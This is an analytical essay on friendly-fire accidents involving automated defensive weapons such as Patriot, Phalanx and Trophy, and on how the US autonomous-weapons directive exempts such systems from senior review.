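On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer reported a ballistic missile, so the battery was carrying out its main task of defending an area. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest explanation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of crew performance after the incidents.

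Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select targets but could not launch anything until someone switched a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a chance to take a second look.

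The standby setting therefore worked as a veto on firing. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. Bringing the launchers to ready also lifted the veto, so the first available launcher fired.

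Hawley believes the interceptor then searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. He doubts the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, gave a somewhat different account in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suggested batteries standing close together had picked up each other's radar signals and matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. He also thought the homing system was faulty, because two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, so it is hard to judge whether the seeker was defective or simply did what its designers intended.

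An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What a crew can be expected to catch

Hawley had warned the Army about this problem 11 years earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few friendly objects at that height to hit by mistake, and people would tolerate a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley calls its software "brittle" in these conditions, meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

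In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army came home confident in the results, though that confidence may have had little basis. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had hit 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation in 1992 credited it with no more than four out of 47. Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished paper that year. The Army then shortened crew training and staffed its batteries with less experienced people.

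Hawley argues that people are poor at the job Patriot gave its operators, which was to guard against the automated system's errors. Someone who watches a reliable machine for months stops checking it. When an error does occur, they have about a minute to notice it, work out what is happening and step in. A general who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot was under a legal requirement for "positive human control", similar to the one in later US policy on autonomous weapons. Hawley says nobody had clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

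The Tornado case supports him. A human crew decided to fire, so the battery had a person in the loop in the ordinary sense. But the crew's only information was the symbol and the missing IFF reply, both of which they had learned to trust, so their approval added very little to the computer's classification.

The Defense Science Board broadly agreed. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators had learned to trust the software. It called for more human control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also criticised the lack of shared information. Much of the time, Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships weren't exchanging data about what they saw, though commanders assumed they were, and a battery could be "very much alone".

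*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It traces the accidents to the way the Army buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers test it only near the end, when changes are expensive. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted in the study, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or mentioned it in operator training.

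Hawley also criticises this way of buying software, so he and *Machine Failing* differ mainly in emphasis. Better training would probably have helped most where operators had other information to check the label against. ZG710's crew might have lived if the operators had known how often the criteria gave wrong results and had been able to call headquarters for a clearer picture. An operator trained to be sceptical but with no other source of information can only wait, which is also risky.

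### The cost of waiting

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required the batteries to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran, not a slow crew, but holding fire against a real missile could have equally bad consequences. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles killed anybody on the coalition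 side. Although the board criticised the automatic protocol, it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require one.

A label that is usually wrong could still justify firing if holding fire would kill more people on average. In the earlier example, there are 199 false labels for every 95 correct ones. Suppose an interceptor always hits, each aircraft mistaken for a missile carries two people, and a real anti-radiation missile would certainly kill *n* people at the battery. Firing every time then kills 398 airmen, while holding fire lets 95*n* people at the battery die. Firing therefore leads to fewer deaths only if *n* is above about 4.2.

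With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, the same calculation requires *n* to be about 96. The criteria are as accurate as before, but missiles are rarer, so there are many more false labels for each correct one. A crew cannot tell from the symbol on the screen how common such missiles are, so someone who knows the whole campaign has to tell them. In 2003, their training concentrated on generic threats instead.

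This arithmetic leaves out the possibility of a short delay. If waiting another 20 seconds would correct most false labels and still leave time to intercept a real missile, firing at once is hard to defend as necessary. The RAF board thought the computer would probably have relabelled ZG710, which suggests that a delay would have helped there. In a mass attack, the same delay for each target could let some missiles through. Hawley also warns of this opposite error, in which operators trust the automation too little and cannot keep up. He supports heavy automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, provided that crews know when to distrust it.

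### What the Army and the RAF changed

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended some simple fixes. He proposed that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off by querying it and checking for a reply, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning light up for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have alerted ZG710's crew that their aircraft was not answering IFF queries. During the war, US commanders barred Patriot crews from leaving launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

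The Army later reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Hawley adds that it introduced extra checks before a launch and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the computer's labels. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But by 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Crews in operational tests continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

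### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Twenty-one years later, a US Navy ship made a very similar mistake with more human involvement. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed force in Yemen, were attacking ships. The Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected, and one of them suffered minor injuries (Associated Press, 2024). The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, and the ship had also targeted a third.

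The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. Nobody had told the people on watch that the IFF was not working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had faults too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so the two jets appeared as "unknown".

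As in Kuwait, the absence of a friendly signal made an aircraft look hostile, although here the faults were in the ship's equipment and the jets' crews had no way of knowing about them. A missile was a more plausible explanation than in 2003, because the Houthis had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had launched drones and cruise missiles at the strike group that same night. But jets were also due to land on the carrier, so friendly aircraft would be flying towards the ships just as missiles would.

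The order to stop firing also came too late. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile had left the ship within about a minute of the first.

The Navy judged its people more harshly than the RAF board had judged the Patriot crew. Its investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". He had lost track of what was happening, and his team could not help him work it out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision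 strongly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The Navy removed the captain from command and started 15 training initiatives.

*Machine Failing* gives a reason to be wary of findings that concentrate on a captain. In 1988 another cruiser with the Aegis combat system, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. The official report referred to the ship's captain more than 70 times and did not mention RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The Gettysburg investigation did cover equipment, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis, including the IFF problem, which officials found affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers.

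## How the Phalanx ship gun reacted to other equipment

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and computer, which navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires without anyone's approval, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to approve a shot. It has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, so a friendly aircraft cannot identify itself to the gun. In three accidents between 1989 and 1996, Phalanx guns fired at a wrecked drone, a cloud of decoy chaff and an aircraft towing a target.

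### From search to cease-fire

One antenna searches the sky and sea around the ship and measures each object's range, bearing, height, heading and speed. The computer then applies several tests, including these:

- The object must be getting closer. The computer discards anything moving away.
- If the object is not heading straight for the ship, it must still be able to turn and hit it.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits.

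Once an object passes, the gun swings towards it, and at about 8 kilometres a second antenna with a narrower, more precise view takes over. The gun opens fire at about 2 kilometres, shooting 50 rounds a second in early models and 75 in later ones. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together, which Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls closed-loop spotting. The computer then determines whether the target has been destroyed. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists "kill assessment and cease fire" among the gun's automatic functions. It also lists both fixed-wing aircraft and cruise missiles as intended targets.

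All three tests concern motion relative to the ship. They contain nothing about who owns the object or what lies behind it.

The U.S. Navy training course *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000) describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target and controls when the gun starts and stops firing. In manual mode, it recommends firing and an operator fires the gun. An operator can override the gun to break off an engagement, but if he takes one second to react, an early model will already have fired 50 rounds. In automatic mode, the crew therefore makes its most important decisions beforehand, when it chooses the mode and the speed limits.

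### A drone that was already falling

On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx at a target drone about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, with the assault ship USS Iwo Jima nearby. The gun hit the drone and, according to secondary accounts, fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. At the time, the Navy told reporters that unidentified objects from El Paso's gun had hit the two men.

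If those accounts are right, the gun followed its ordinary rule of continuing to fire at an approaching object that could still reach the ship. The computer had no measurement that distinguished a wreck from a diving missile or showed that the Iwo Jima was in the line of fire.

The gun probably met its specification, though one could object that the specification included kill assessment and that the computer had failed to detect a kill. Continuing to fire was defensible for El Paso's own safety because wreckage can also be dangerous. In 1983 the Phalanx on USS Antrim destroyed a drone at close range, and the debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. A gun that stopped firing at the first hit would do nothing about debris like that. The exercise planners were responsible for keeping other ships out of the way.

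### Chaff from a friendly battleship

Before dawn on 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in the Gulf when an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the allied ships. One crashed into the sea shortly after launch. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. The Missouri had launched chaff to draw the missile away. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, 2 to 3 miles off the battleship's port side, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

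The Missouri's chaff attracted the friendly radar on the Jarrett's gun, just as it was supposed to attract the missile's radar. The gun had no information that the chaff had come from the Missouri or that the Missouri was behind it. As with the Patriot battery and the F-16, testing the gun and the chaff separately would have missed the problem, and a mathematical proof about the gun would have needed to include other ships' decoys.

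It is less clear that the gun worked as specified. The U.S. Department of Defense says it "malfunctioned" "for some reason" and gives no technical cause. Chaff drifts with the wind, so the computer should have rejected it as too slow under the tests described above. Perhaps the crew had set the minimum speed very low, or the radar mismeasured the speed of a cloud that was still spreading. Either would explain the burst, but there is no public evidence for either.

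Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, but its rounds can travel 5.5 kilometres, so they could hit the Missouri even though it was too far away for the gun to defend. The rounds had lost most of their energy by the time they reached the ship, which is why the others only dented the metal.

### An aircraft towing a target

On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6E Intruder towed a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri so its crew could practise with their Phalanx. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise tested how quickly the crew could identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire. The weather was clear, but the gun shot down the jet instead of the target. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri picked them up.

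In October 1996, the Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. It also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). A Japanese navy official had initially suggested a mechanical problem (*Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

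Reports differ on how far the target was behind the jet. A Japanese defence official quoted in The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) put the cable at 100 yards, while the newspaper said that aircraft usually tow targets up to three miles behind them. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres and a speed of 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. At that speed, the target would have been 31 to 34 seconds behind the jet. With a 100-yard cable, it would have been about half a second behind, too little time for anyone to time an order between the two. The inquiry's finding makes more sense with the long cable, because the officer could then have waited until the jet had passed and was flying away, when the gun's first test would have excluded it.

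When the order came, the Intruder was an approaching fixed-wing aircraft within the gun's speed limits, the kind of object Phalanx was built to shoot. By another account, the radar found the target first and then followed the cable up to the jet. The gun had no way to represent that the jet carried people and the other object was the target. It appears to have met its specification, just as Patriot's broad criteria correctly matched a landing Tornado. On the inquiry's account, a human had given the order to fire, so the accident is poor evidence that human control over firing makes the gun safe.

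### How many seconds are left

The argument for automatic fire is that a crew has very little time to respond to a sea-skimming missile. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), a US Navy article, describes threats "seconds from impact" and responses faster than a person can manage. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the speed of the 1991 Silkworm missile as 605 knots, or about 311 metres per second. At that speed, a missile flying straight at a ship covers the last 8 kilometres in 26 seconds and the last nautical mile, roughly the range at which Phalanx opens fire, in 6 seconds.

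A short delay also moves the interception closer to the ship. If the gun fires when this missile is one nautical mile away, and we ignore air resistance, the first rounds meet it about 1,440 metres out. If an operator takes three seconds to respond to a recommendation to fire, the rounds meet it at about 720 metres. The gun then has half as long to correct its aim, and if it does destroy the missile, the debris is more likely to reach the ship, as it did in the Antrim accident with only a practice drone.

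In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby because nobody expected an attack. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, officials said that the plane fired from about 12 miles away, but that the first warning apparently came from a lookout seconds before impact. By then it was too late to change the gun's mode. The ship's radar had apparently given no warning either, so it is uncertain whether an automatic setting would have saved the crew, but the gun could not have done so on standby.

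In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. From that distance, a missile as fast as the Silkworm would have reached the ship in about 5 seconds.

### Restrictions set in advance

Because there is so little time once a missile is close, most safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The simplest is to keep the gun in manual mode or on standby when friendly aircraft are nearby and switch it to automatic when an attack is likely. This works only if somebody predicts the attack, and the Stark's crew did not.

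A firing sector limits the directions in which the gun may shoot. A ship 270 metres long, seen side-on from 4 kilometres, fills about 4 degrees of the horizon, so blocking that angle and a margin on either side would keep most stray rounds away from it. Jarrett would have lost little protection. The Missouri was beyond the gun's effective range, so the gun could not have defended it anyway, and the block would only have weakened Jarrett's own defence against missiles from that direction.

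Both ships were free to move, however, so a blocked angle can become wrong within a few minutes. The gun would need continuous updates on other ships' positions. Phalanx is designed to take very few inputs from its own ship so that it can keep working when the ship is damaged. Feeding it more information about friendly ships would make it depend on equipment that an attack might destroy.

Another safeguard is to let the crew see what the gun is aiming at. The current version, Block 1B, has a camera, which the U.S. Navy describes as a stabilised electro-optic sensor. It was meant mainly for use against small boats, helicopters and drones, but an operator can also use it to identify a target by eye. Such a check could have saved the Intruder, which was flying in clear skies during an exercise, but it would help much less against a missile 6 seconds away.

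Engineers can also change the ammunition. The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs over its bases, where rounds that miss could fall on people, so it fires rounds that destroy themselves in flight if they hit nothing. The ship's gun fires solid tungsten, which is better at piercing a missile but keeps going after a miss. Self-destructing rounds might have spared the Missouri, depending on how far they flew before exploding, and they would not have required anyone to know where the battleship was.

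### Soldiers beside a protected vehicle

Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which use radar to detect an incoming rocket or missile and launch something to destroy it just before it hits. Trophy, an Israeli system fitted to American Abrams tanks, works much like a smaller Phalanx. According to its datasheet (Leonardo DRS, 2023), the radar detects and classifies the threat, the computer tracks it and works out where to intercept it, and the system alerts the crew and fires if the threat endangers the vehicle.

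A person has even less time to intervene here. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second (illustrative figures) arrives in 0.4 seconds. The crew can define protection zones before a fight, but nobody has time to check whether a soldier has just walked into the path of the countermeasure.

Leonardo DRS says Trophy engages only threats that endanger "the platform", meaning the vehicle. On a literal reading, the system would ignore a rocket that was going to miss the tank and hit the soldiers next to it. If the rocket was going to hit the tank, the system would intercept it close to those soldiers. The rule limits unnecessary firing, but it doesn't weigh the danger to people outside against that to people inside.

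The manufacturers dispute how great that danger is. Critics have compared Trophy's countermeasure to a shotgun blast. An official from Rafael, its Israeli developer, told Breaking Defense that it was more like "a sniper shot", in which a few metal projectiles formed by an explosion hit a precise point on the warhead to disable it without setting it off. This doesn't always work, and some test videos show fireballs. Rafael still put the risk of harm to nearby troops or civilians at less than 1%, a manufacturer's claim whose meaning depends on how close those people are standing.

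The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has published more limited findings. In *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, from its 2018 review, DOT&E warns that a successful interception can still leave damage to the vehicle or its crew. Soldiers on foot lack the crew's armour and are likely to be close by, since, according to the same review, the Army intends Bradley fighting vehicles with Iron Fist, another Israeli system, to support dismounted infantry. A later DOT&E review found that Trophy intercepted most threats "in basic range conditions" and reserved the final assessment for a classified report.

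After live-fire tests of Iron Fist on the Bradley ended in October 2022, the Army reported that the system performed much better than before (Dunn, 2023, *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*). But DOT&E said it could not judge the effectiveness of production systems because the programming and calibration had changed so many times during testing. The Army planned to repeat the tests with systems representative of those it would field.

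## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its exemptions for defence

Phalanx, Trophy and Patriot in its automatic mode all fire without human approval. The US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), was the first major update, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre, a former Pentagon official, led the group that drafted the original.

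The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, but it requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. Several kinds of defensive weapon are exempt from this requirement and need only the department's ordinary approvals.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank the candidates, time the shot and steer the missile. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. If an operator sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because its software picks the individual tanks.

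A weapon's category can depend on its operating mode. Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and autonomous in automatic mode. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous when it comes up for approval.

The main exemptions for defence apply only to "operator-supervised" weapons, which let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not define what level is unacceptable, so it is unclear how this applies to systems such as Phalanx and Trophy, which can do damage before an operator has time to react. If a single wrong shot is unacceptable, nobody can supervise such a system in the directive's sense, but an off switch may be enough if only a series of wrong shots is unacceptable.

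### Human judgment and senior review

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection" but not this phrase. Presumably a commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing where the weapon operates, for how long and in which mode. The requirement cannot mean that a person approves each shot, because an autonomous weapon by definition fires without such approval. Approving each shot doesn't guarantee much judgment, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

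An engineer cannot test whether a level of judgment is "appropriate", but other requirements in the directive are closer to a specification. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its displays must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have helped the tactical director who gave the "ready" order to the Patriot batteries in 2003.

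The senior review happens twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve it before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

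An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and realistic testing, and officials should document why it is exempt. The exemption removes scrutiny by senior officials who do not run the programme. For other weapons, those officials must verify, among other things, that the targeting logic and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". The general testing rules aim to prevent unintended engagements, but they do not separately require this check.

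### How the exemptions changed between 2012 and 2023

The table compares the exemptions for supervised weapons in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive with those in the 2023 version.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Places | "Manned installations" | "Installations with personnel", including defence by a networked weapon somewhere else |
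| Crewed vehicles and ships | "Onboard defense" | "Onboard and/or networked defense" |
| Uncrewed vehicles and ships | Not included | Included if "operationally deployed" |
| Kind of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same for places and crewed platforms; no condition for uncrewed ones |

Some of the changes matter little. Human Rights Watch (2023), in an analysis with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, noted that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the glossary defines an operator as a person, so this change alone does not alter the definition's meaning.

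The addition of uncrewed vehicles matters much more. The 2023 text limits the exemption to materiel targets, meaning equipment, but extends it to weapons that protect a machine with nobody aboard. The conditions for those weapons are also looser. A weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only if it provides "local defense" against an attack that is time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defenders, while a weapon that protects an uncrewed ship only has to be "defending" it. The difference is probably deliberate, because the directive's flow chart also applies the condition about attacks only to places and platforms with people.

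The condition partly serves the purpose of the imminence requirement in self-defence law, but it is missing where no life is directly at stake. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt even if it fires at vessels loitering nearby. Rules of engagement may still forbid the shot, but the senior officials would not have examined the design.

According to Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thought the addition had made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot. It could also make armed humanoids easier to develop. These do not appear to have got beyond demonstrations, though there is little public evidence about military projects.

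The directive does not mention humanoids, and it excludes unarmed platforms, so a humanoid that only carries supplies is outside its scope. However, a humanoid with capable hands could pick up a rifle and might need only a software update to use it. The directive would then apply. It is unclear whether a walking robot counts as a "vehicle". If it does, a humanoid that shot down drones to protect itself under an operator's supervision would not need senior review.

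### An attacking boat with people in it

Suppose a speedboat carrying four people races towards a US Navy vessel, and an operator-supervised gun on the vessel selects the boat and fires. The boat is equipment, but the shots will probably kill the people in it. The directive does not specify whether the boat counts as a "materiel target", and it relies on a separate dictionary of military terms to define "materiel".

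The exemption probably covers the boat. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the gun's software has identified a boat. The directive's examples of target groups are aircraft, tanks and vessels, which usually have people inside. If "materiel" excluded anything with a crew, a ship's gun that could engage piloted aircraft would lose its exemption, which the drafters probably did not intend.

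The 2012 wording gives much the same result, because software that selects a boat has not selected a human. The new wording could change the result for targets that are neither people nor equipment, perhaps a building.

On this reading, the exemption depends on what the software aims at, not on who dies. The gun has a materiel target if it homes in on the heat of the engine but not if it homes in on the person steering, although all four people may die either way. The exemption would also cover a weapon that fires at a truck full of soldiers but not one that fires at the same soldiers after they climb out.

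The limit also depends on correct classification. A fishing boat hurrying home could match criteria based on speed and heading, just as the Tornado matched Patriot's criteria for a missile.

The boat case can be worked through with invented numbers. If firing would kill four people and a successful attack would kill 20 of the Navy vessel's crew, the expected number of deaths from holding fire is 20 times the probability that the boat is attacking. If every life counts equally, which the law of war does not require, firing saves lives on average when that probability is above 20%. If the Navy vessel is uncrewed, holding fire kills no one directly, so this comparison does not justify firing at any probability. The case for firing then has to rest on the vessel's value to the mission or on the people who would be in danger without it.

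### When the software or the surroundings change

After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must be tested to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features". The tests must also identify new operating states, or new combinations of settings and conditions. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the Pentagon's operational test office may require new tests of the whole system.

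Testing a new feature by itself can miss problems in how it interacts with existing ones. In 2003, Patriot had two firing modes and its launchers could be on standby or ready, which gives four states and 12 possible moves between them. Lieutenant White was killed after a move from standby to ready in automatic mode. Adding one more feature that can be on or off doubles the states to eight and raises the possible moves to 56. Somebody has to check which of those moves, if any, are impossible in practice.

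The duty to retest changes "to the system" might not cover the standby arrangement, because units introduced it by using existing switches in a new way and the software didn't change. A commander's duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing and training might cover it.

The directive also requires the military service that owns a weapon to monitor whether changes in the weapon's surroundings call for more tests. Such changes can make the weapon's labels less reliable even if its software stays the same, as the large number of friendly flights did for Patriot in Iraq.

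A weapon that has passed senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An exempt weapon has no earlier approval, so this rule does not apply to it. Its owner could replace the software that recognises targets, and the change would need testing but no senior review as long as the intended use still fitted the exemption. Commanders need approval to use or modify the weapon outside the exemption, so a new purpose can trigger a senior review.

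In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Six projects had identified risks in field use. The office that teaches staff about the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The GAO's review concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than the directive, and some projects were at an early stage. However, the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy.

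A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 reduces repeat checks on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This is reasonable when two services buy identical equipment, but people may not know that a change has created new risk until they have reviewed it.

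### The case for and against the exemption

DefenseScoop (2023) described the exempt systems as "more defensive in nature". Familiarity is a better argument than speed for letting them skip senior review. The military already knows these weapons well, so officials' time is better spent on new kinds. Review could also be harmful if it delays protection that a ship or base needs now. Speed is the usual reason for automating these systems, but it does not alone justify the exemption, because the review takes place long before an attack and does not slow the response to one.

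The best argument for the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is that their attackers will often be uncrewed too. When a supply robot's gun destroys an incoming drone, the intended target has nobody in it, and the soldiers waiting for the supplies benefit. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. An army that relies on robots in such a war needs some way to protect them, and posting a person beside each one as a guard would remove much of the advantage of using them.

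Patriot and Phalanx are familiar weapons built for the kind of defence that the directive exempts, but both have killed people on their own side. A senior review might not have prevented those deaths, since nobody acted on the warnings from Patriot's own tests. Still, the record does not support treating a defensive purpose as evidence of low risk. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and outsiders have even less to examine when a weapon is exempt from review.

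The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is reasonable when the target is a drone or missile, but hard to justify when it is a crewed boat. Changing "materiel" to "unoccupied" in that clause would exclude crewed boats. Software often cannot detect whether a boat is occupied, but the Pentagon could require designers to assume that it is unless they have good evidence otherwise.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter limits. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC has called for a binding treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC is concerned that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling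 to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The directive's exemption also doesn't cover weapons that select people as targets. The Pentagon can still use such a weapon if the senior officials approve and it is otherwise lawful, whereas the ICRC's proposal would ban it outright. The proposal would allow a gun that fires only at equipment, subject to restrictions, if the gun was predictable. The boat is a hard case under the proposal too, because the answer depends on whether firing at an occupied boat "directly" targets the people in it.

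### The position at the end of 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed by the end of September, and no new version had been publicly reported by early December, though one may exist. Under the order, the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order does not mention human judgment, so it is uncertain whether the 2023 standard will survive unchanged.

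The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine suggests that the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems, but it also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx has done both for decades, so the official's statement can be true only if Phalanx's computer doesn't count as AI.

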